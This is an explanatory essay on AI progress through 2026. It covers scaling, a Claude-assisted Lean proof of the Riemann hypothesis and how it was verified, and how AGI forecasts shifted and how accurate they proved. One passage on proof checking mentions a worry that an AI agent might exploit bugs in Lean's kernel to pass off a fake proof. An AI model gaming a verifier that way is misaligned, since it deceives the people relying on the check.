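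### More of the same, or something new?

GPT-4.5 is the closest there has been to a public test of scale alone. It was OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025, and it had not been trained to reason at length. It scored 10% on ARC-AGI-1, twice GPT-4o's score but far below the 53% that the released version of o3 reached two months later. Sutskever, who had done much to establish pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had conceded at a conference in December 2024 that the method would end in its current form because there was only one internet to learn from.

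On the other hand, the additions depend on that recipe. Training by trial and reward can only strengthen right answers the model already sometimes produces. If a model solves a problem in 25% of attempts, a group of 16 answers will almost always contain a right one. If it succeeds in 0.1% of attempts, about 98% of the groups will contain none, and the model will learn nothing from them. The large models of 2023 mattered partly because they were good enough for this kind of training to work.

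De Freitas's list was so broad that almost any successful change would have fitted it. It included memory and new data, so he could claim that later developments proved him right. Most people took a simpler claim from his post, that bigger models would be enough, and that claim did not hold up.

Marcus was right that language models needed help with reasoning and that explicit, rule-following software would provide some of it. But most of the improvement came from further training of the same kind of network, not from knowledge people had written as rules. LeCun was right that the models were weak at correcting errors and limited by fixed computation, but developers reduced both weaknesses without the major redesign he had called for. They have made less progress on his objection that text teaches too little about the physical world.

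### The Riemann hypothesis

The best evidence so far of what the extended recipe can do comes from mathematics. Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, become rarer as numbers grow, and mathematicians can estimate how many there are below any given number. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the true count is always close to the estimate. It states that the zeta function, which is closely connected with the primes, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers with real part ½. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that depend on the hypothesis being true.

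In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found a related result about the zeta function, which Anthropic called an unintended by-product of the attempt. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. Although this was fair to the paper reporting the result, it was a poor basis for predicting how long a proof would take.

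On 20 November, about three months later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had developed with Claude over roughly six weeks. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he chose which avenues to pursue while Claude proposed and worked out arguments. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes his remark that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Outsiders can check the proof themselves, but they have only his word for this division of labour, and Anthropic was listing its shares on the stock market that same week.

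Alpöge had written the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. It ran to about 17 million lines. A day later, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

- the statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, where experts had already examined it
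- dozens of people had compiled the code without errors
- two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement
- several proof checkers, including some from third parties, accepted the exported proof

The third check is important because a program can prove something trivial under a famous name. The fourth guards against faults in Lean. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in the kernel that year, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being asked. His checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. According to the full statement in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), that guarantee assumes only standard set theory. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University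 of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

The certificate covers the original hypothesis. Alpöge's argument also proves a generalised version for a wider family of functions. On 25 November, a team at Anthropic released a rewrite of about 76,000 lines. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that the rewrite had passed several independent checks. According to the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic used Claude to shorten it.

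People do not yet fully understand the proof. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard made this point in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He was very excited to have a proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. Alpöge admitted that he had not mastered all of the mathematics around the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, described the proof as "found and formally verified" in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of 4 December, but wrote that reaching a rigorous human understanding would be arduous. It has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, Techno-Science reports.

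The proof is correct beyond reasonable doubt, but it still has to be explained and credit assigned. It is hard to reconcile with the claim that systems built on language models can't reason, since Lean can reject bad steps but doesn't supply good ones. Bubeck had said in 2023 that GPT-4 couldn't produce a proof that nobody knew how to find. Three and a half years later, a system based on a language model produced one for perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics.

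The proof is also a counterexample to the simple version of LeCun's error argument. If a model wrote 17 million lines with an average of one uncorrected error per million, the chance of a flawless result would be about 1 in 24 million. Claude must have made many mistakes, but Lean made it possible to find them before anything else depended on them. Anthropic reports that Claude also worked largely alone for 11 days to write a machine-checked proof of Fermat's last theorem, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians already knew how to prove the theorem, so that project mainly showed that Claude could sustain work on a long task.

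These results depended heavily on the checker. As de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, told a workshop that April, "an AI said so" is not mathematics without a verifier. Few other subjects have a verifier. In the same month as the Riemann proof, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI used Astra to write an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity. According to VentureBeat, other scientists have not verified the proposal and are contesting it.

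Formal checking also does not establish that a formal statement matches the intended mathematical claim. When Anthropic released a Lean proof about the difficulty of algebraic computations that November, only AI readers had judged whether the two matched, according to the accompanying paper. The Riemann proof avoided this problem because people had already examined its formal statement.

Writing is even harder to grade. In late November, thezvi described AIs as "remarkably bad" at it and quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who kept trying to get good prose out of them and found it very hard. Another user in the same newsletter called Google's latest model great at writing. These are only opinions, but developers can't train for good prose as they train for correct proofs partly because there is no agreed way to settle such disagreements.

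### Superintelligence and driving lessons

On 22 November, Elon Musk responded to the news on X, writing that undeniable superintelligence had arrived and welcoming everyone to the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses people and speeds up technological change. El Cronista (2026) noted that he didn't say which model he meant and gave no specific evidence in the post.

LeCun replied that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". According to NDTV (2026), he pointed out that no car could yet drive itself anywhere and in all conditions (level-5 autonomy), even though Musk's companies had billions of hours of training data and most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. He added that no robot came close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

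One user answered that a 17-year-old has really had 17 years of training. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 100,000 hours, still only a ten-thousandth of a billion hours. The user also came close to conceding LeCun's point, since LeCun believes AI systems lack what children learn about the world before they sit in a car.

Another user objected that self-driving cars were already superhuman and carrying paying passengers. Such taxis do exist, but they operate in areas their companies have chosen and prepared for, which is a lower standard than LeCun's. Many human drivers wouldn't meet his standard either, though, since few people can drive safely in every kind of weather and terrain.

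The proof shows that a language model with a good checker and an expert to direct it can outdo every mathematician on an extremely hard problem. It doesn't show superintelligence in the usual sense of surpassing people at nearly everything, so Musk's claim went well beyond the evidence. LeCun's examples show that AI's abilities were still very uneven at the end of 2026. They are weaker evidence against language models specifically, because most of the companies' driving data came from systems with a different purpose, and nobody had tested whether Claude could learn to drive from 20 hours of lessons.

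They also concern physical skills, which some definitions of AGI leave out. But driving and housework test whether the methods work where attempts can't be checked easily and reliably. A failed proof attempt uses only computing time, so Claude could make as many as Anthropic was willing to pay for. A self-driving car has to get most of its decisions right the first time, unless a simulator can show its mistakes accurately enough for it to practise there.

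## How did forecasters read the advances, and how accurate were they?

Between early 2022 and late 2023, forecasters moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier, some by more than a decade. They had good reason to, because language models were improving faster than most of them had predicted. It is still unknown whether the new dates are more accurate than the old ones, because none of the AGI questions described here had been resolved by late 2026.

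### How the dates moved

Metaculus, a website that combines the probabilities its users enter, has two well-known questions about AGI. The first is when a single system will be "weakly general". The system must do well in a text conversation with judges, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, outscore three quarters of candidates on the SAT's mathematics section, and learn to explore the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The second is about a "general" system, which must pass harder tests, such as assembling a model car from instructions.

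In January 2022 the median Metaculus forecast for the weakly general system was about 2042. By that summer, after the release of DALL-E 2, Gato and Google's language model PaLM, it was about 2028, and for much of 2023 it was 2026 or 2027. Metaculus users therefore made most of this revision before ChatGPT was released. For the general system, the forecast moved from the mid-2050s to about 2040 by the end of 2022, and to about 2032 after the release of GPT-4.

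In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built an influential model of when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The model estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using the human brain as a guide, and when someone could afford it. Her median was about 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

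Cotra's most important reason for moving her forecast ten years earlier was that she had lowered the threshold for what she was forecasting. She had previously imagined a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does, particularly in science. She now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because faster AI research would soon produce the rest. She described the revision as the result of gradual changes in her thinking over two years rather than a response to any one event.

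One reader found it odd that Cotra's numbers implied the probability of transformative AI would rise by 3.75 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by only one point a year in the following decade. Cotra replied that spending on training couldn't keep rising so fast, so if the boom didn't produce transformative AI, progress would slow afterwards. The reader accepted that but doubted that anyone could know the slowdown would begin around 2040.

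AI researchers as a group changed their minds later. The research project AI Impacts has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. The main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Each person gives three pairs of year and probability, and AI Impacts fits a curve to them. It then averages the curves and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. A separate question is about the automation of every occupation.

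| Survey | Researchers | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gave 2059, later recalculated as 2060, for its question about when machines would be able to do every task. The survey opened on 12 June 2022, about a month after DeepMind presented Gato. Metaculus users had just moved a date by more than ten years, but the surveyed researchers' date was almost the same as in 2016. The two groups weren't necessarily contradicting each other. A better language model makes a pass in SAT mathematics more likely, but it is much weaker evidence that machines will soon do every task, including physical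 ones.

AI researchers substantially revised their forecasts after ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that the date by which they expected machines to outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but the paper found that this made little difference to the answers.

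The same researchers revised their forecasts for particular tasks much less. On the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. The wait for high-level machine intelligence shrank by about a third, from 37 years to 24, which is a large change even allowing for distant dates having more room to move. The new date seems to reflect a change in the researchers' general outlook more than new estimates of what AI could soon do.

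### Why one survey gave dates decades apart

In every survey, the date by which researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people was at least 56 years from the date they gave for every occupation. The two dates should be close together, because an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too. The gap already existed in 2016, when researchers expected machines to need 122 years to take over every occupation, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

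AI Impacts puts the two wordings to different people chosen at random, so the gap probably isn't a disagreement between two kinds of researcher. Grace and colleagues said they did not know what caused it, but suggested several possibilities:

- only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption
- people may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks"
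- people may have estimated when businesses would adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only whether it was feasible
- before answering about all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job likely to be among the last to go

The last explanation seems the most promising. It is easy to imagine a machine that does "every task" without picturing any of them, but much harder when thinking of a particular surgeon. The suggestion about physical work fits less well with the jobs people named. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the natural and social sciences with 77. Many of these AI researchers apparently thought something close to their own job would be among the last to be automated.

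Even the form of the answer affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the years in which they thought the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the chance that it would arrive within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, the forecast was 17 years away for people who answered in the first form and 34 years away for those who answered in the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two, and nobody knows which form is more accurate.

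Changing the wording therefore moved the forecast by 17 to 69 years, while the forecast moved by 13 years over the year in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Any single date from these surveys is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. Changes between surveys are more informative, because the wording stayed nearly the same. In 2023, even the question format that gives later dates produced a shorter wait than the previous year's combined forecast, so the researchers really did expect faster progress than before.

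Survey results also depend on who answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. There may also be a bias in the other direction. Only 10% of the researchers invited to the latest survey in December 2024 responded, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. The survey's organisers thought that employees of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

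### The dates in 2026

AI Impacts published the December 2024 survey in September 2026, so the forecast of 2042 was already 21 months old when it appeared. When the researchers answered, OpenAI's o1 was new and no language model had achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

In July 2026, the Metaculus forecast for a weakly general system was August 2028, one or two years later than the date forecast in 2023. This is strange after three years of rapid progress, but the question's wording probably explains much of it. A single system must pass all four tests, and although GPT-4 could already do well enough in SAT mathematics, few developers have a reason to spend money on Montezuma's Revenge. The forecast for the harder question was October 2032, about the same as after GPT-4, so the expected wait had shortened by roughly three years.

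The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives later dates for a different definition. The institute surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. It counts a system as AGI only if it can do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile did in 2025. The system also can't cost more than five times as much as a person. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

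Newspapers could easily misread the figure of 2050, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never reaches agreement this century. To get an overall chance of 50%, one needs the year by which 62.5% of the arrivals have happened, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts gave 2050 for half of the arrivals and 2065 for three quarters, so the answer lies around 2057. (This is only approximate, because it combines medians from different people.)

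*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the AI Futures forecasters, who partly base their model on METR's time horizons, shortened their timelines slightly. In late November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. The change came amid a series of scientific results that included the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Legg can see unpublished work, but like the company leaders who made predictions around the start of 2023, he has a commercial interest in optimism.

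These dates run from 2028 to 2098, but much of the spread arises because the forecasters answered different questions. A system could satisfy Metaculus' weaker question while failing in most occupations, so we can learn little about how much the forecasters disagree by comparing that date with the one for every occupation.

### How far should a demonstration move a forecast?

Bayes' rule shows how much an impressive demonstration should change a forecast, given how likely the demonstration would be with and without AGI on the way. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within five years. A company then presents a system that writes and draws far better than earlier ones. If AGI is that close, the forecaster thinks, such a demonstration is 95% likely this year. If AGI is further away, it is still 60% likely, because wealthy companies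 with a method that works will keep producing impressive systems. The new probability is

P(AGI within five years | demonstration) = (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 15%

The forecaster's confidence should rise by only five percentage points. The result depends mostly on how often impressive demonstrations occur when AGI is distant.

| Chance of the demonstration if AGI is distant | Probability of AGI within five years, after seeing it |
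|---|---|
| 90% | 10.5% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 10% | 51% |

People who thought DALL-E 2 or ChatGPT showed that AGI was near were in effect using the figure in the bottom row. Earlier advances support a higher figure. Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997, the best players of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, and a Go champion in 2016. Each win looked astonishing at the time, but AGI did not follow within five years of any of them.

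Four demonstrations like the one in the example, for text, images, video and sound, would justify a larger change, from 10% to 41%, if they were independent. But the four media improved partly for the same reasons, so a forecaster who has already seen better text and images should find progress in sound much less surprising. The probability should therefore end up closer to 15% than to 41%.

A year without a demonstration would have been more informative. With the same numbers, it should lower the probability that AGI is close from 10% to 1.4%, because such a year would be very unlikely if AGI were close. The advances of 2022 and 2023 were therefore better evidence that the field had not stalled than that AGI was imminent.

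The rule can also show what a real revision implied. Suppose a typical Metaculus user in January 2022 gave a weakly general system a 10% chance of arriving by 2028 (again an invented figure). A median forecast of 2028 that summer meant a 50% chance. The user's odds would have risen from 1:9 to 1:1, so they must have judged the spring's research nine times as likely if the system was going to arrive by 2028 as if it wasn't. The ratio in the earlier example is only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6.

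A ratio of nine is defensible for the weakly general system, because better language models directly help with three of its four tests. It is much harder to defend for AGI that can do most human work. Legg's 2026 revision from 50% to 65% implies a ratio of only about 1.9, so he treated a remarkable month of results as roughly twice as likely if AGI was due by 2028 as if it was not.

### Forecasts that have come due

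Forecasts of test scores are easier to judge because they have dates and numbers. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for 30 June 2022. One was MATH, a collection of difficult problems from school competitions. The best score on it was then about 7%.

The forecasters expected a top score of 12.7% on the benchmark. Google's Minerva, announced just before the deadline, scored 50.3%. Benaich and Hogarth explain that its developers trained a language model further on scientific and mathematical text, had it write out intermediate steps, and took the most common of many answers. The benchmark checks only the final answer, so a correct result doesn't show that every step was valid. This doesn't excuse the forecasters' error, because they were predicting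 the same kind of score.

The forecasters also expected 57.1% on the exam benchmark MMLU, where Chinchilla reached 67.5%. Their forecast for recognising actions in video was only about two points too low, and their forecast for recognising pictures altered to fool the program was too high, at 70.4% against an actual 66.6%. They underestimated what more data, computation and better prompting would do for language models, rather than simply assuming slow progress across AI. Language models were the part of the field that mattered most over the next year.

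The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, had a similar result over a longer period. Its 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast AI's scores in June 2025 and estimated the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes.

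| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but they also thought each outcome was unlikely. One mistaken assumption about the speed of progress in language models would produce all four failures, so they aren't independent. The superforecasters evidently made this mistake despite their record elsewhere.

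Even after GPT-4, researchers continued to underestimate progress in mathematics. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, they gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems, within 27 years. The Riemann hypothesis was proved three years later. A mathematician directed Claude's work on the proof, so whether Claude met the survey's description is debatable, but it came much closer than a forecast of 2050 suggests. The same researchers expected AI to need 17 years to install the wiring in a new home, and that forecast does not yet look wrong.

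Forecasters still disagreed widely about AI's prospects in mathematics in 2025. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the prize problems by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%.

Each input to Cotra's model can be checked separately. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that she had been close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper. But she had assumed that better methods would make training 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to almost a fourfold improvement, and 200% a year to a 243-fold improvement. Cotra had written that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

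### The State of AI Report's scorecard

Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth published nine predictions for the coming year in October 2022, seven weeks before ChatGPT. A year later, the team behind the next edition counted five hits, one partial success and three misses, or 61% with half credit for the partial. Seven of the predictions concerned generative AI or the companies developing it. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), a page that lists every verdict since 2018, gives these grounds:

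| Prediction for the year to autumn 2023 | Verdict | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind trains a 10-billion-parameter successor to Gato | Miss | No public research of this kind |
| A leading language model learns from ten times as much data as Chinchilla | Hit | GPT-4 reportedly used about 13 trillion tokens, Chinchilla 1.4 trillion |
| Generative audio tools attract over 100,000 developers | Hit | ElevenLabs and Resemble.ai each claimed over a million users |
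| A big technology company invests over $1 billion in an AGI or open-source AI company | Hit | Microsoft invested a further $10 billion in OpenAI |
| A site for user-generated content makes a deal with an AI company over training data | Hit | OpenAI licensed Shutterstock's data for six years |
| Investors put over $100 million into dedicated AI alignment organisations | Hit | Anthropic raised up to $4 billion |
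| Nvidia forms a strategic relationship with an AGI company | Partial | It invested in several such companies |

The other two predictions, that a well-known chip start-up would collapse and that a politician would back regulating AGI laboratories like biological ones, were wrong.

State of AI Report (2026) acknowledges that the report's predictions are graded in-house, and some of the verdicts are generous. One prediction was for a model trained on ten times as much data as Chinchilla, but GPT-4's reported 13 trillion tokens are 9.3 times Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion, and OpenAI has never confirmed the 13 trillion figure. The model was also supposed to prove that adding data helps more than adding parameters. GPT-4 couldn't prove that because, by unofficial estimates, it also had far more parameters than Chinchilla.

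The audio prediction was about developers, but the evidence is a count of users. Shutterstock is a library of pictures that people contribute, which makes it quite different from Reddit, the example in the original wording. Reddit made its own deals with Google and OpenAI in 2024, after the deadline. On alignment funding, State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* (2026) cites a different Anthropic investment, of $450 million in May 2023. Either investment is large enough, but Anthropic also sells a chatbot, so a sceptic could argue that it is not a dedicated alignment organisation.

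The prediction about Microsoft's investment was the most clearly correct. If a stricter judge counted the data and alignment predictions as partial successes, the score would fall from 61% to 50%, which is still respectable for predictions of specific events within one year. But the predictions were about money, deals and the size of training runs, and none covered what a model would be able to do. The scorecard therefore doesn't show whether the forecasters anticipated GPT-4's improvement.

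The report's later record suggests that timing was the usual problem. The 2023 edition predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion to train a single model. The report counted this as a miss a year later, but says it has since come true. Percy Liang's forecast about video was also right about the direction of progress but wrong about the date, as was Scott Alexander's early guess that image generators would stop muddling their prompts within months.

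### Better forecasts in 2025

Later forecasters were more accurate on benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted results for the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the actual results.

| Measure | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
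| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to Python software | 55% or 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 2% or 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The table gives two starting points for some benchmarks because OpenAI's o3 raised the best score while the survey was open. Some forecasters therefore had a much smaller gain left to predict, which makes the accuracy on FrontierMath less impressive. The participants were also recruited mostly through a newsletter and posts about AI forecasting, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. People who always expect fast progress will look accurate when progress is fast, but the median forecast was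 still too low on four of the five benchmarks, and it missed by 20 points on Cybench.

They did worse on revenue, which was almost twice the forecast. Most had apparently extrapolated from revenue doubling or tripling each year, but it grew almost fivefold. Although the starting figure was also out of date, correcting it would have raised a forecast of threefold growth to only about $19 billion.

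In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest time horizon on METR's tests at the end of the year, at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its results, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert had expected the increase to take just over eight months, but more than four-fifths of it came within three weeks.

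### Do good benchmark forecasters also forecast AGI well?

The 2025 forecasts provide little evidence that people who predict benchmark scores accurately also have a better idea of when AGI will arrive. According to Epoch AI, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament likewise found no relationship between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and how dangerous they thought AI would be in the long run.

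Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. One may think that a model able to repair most software faults will soon automate AI research, while the other thinks that real research involves years of messy work that no benchmark includes. They could make identical forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and still give AGI dates 20 years apart. If the score matches their forecast, it won't show whose reasoning about AGI is better.

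Only questions closer to AGI can distinguish between forecasters who disagree about when it will arrive, and these take much longer to answer. If one forecaster gives AGI a 65% chance by the end of 2028, as Legg does, and another gives it 10%, the first will have given the outcome 6.5 times the probability the second did if AGI arrives by then. If it doesn't, the second will have given the outcome about 2.6 times the probability the first did (0.90/0.35). A forecaster can easily gain a 2.6-to-1 advantage by luck, so a single missed date won't show who understands AI better.

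The result will also depend on who decides whether AGI has arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves that to a vote of its panel, whose members may disagree about the facts or the definition. The State of AI Report will have to decide for itself. It describes its predictions as named events with thresholds and deadlines, but its scorecard lists one of the nine forecasts in the 2026 report only as "AGI 2027".
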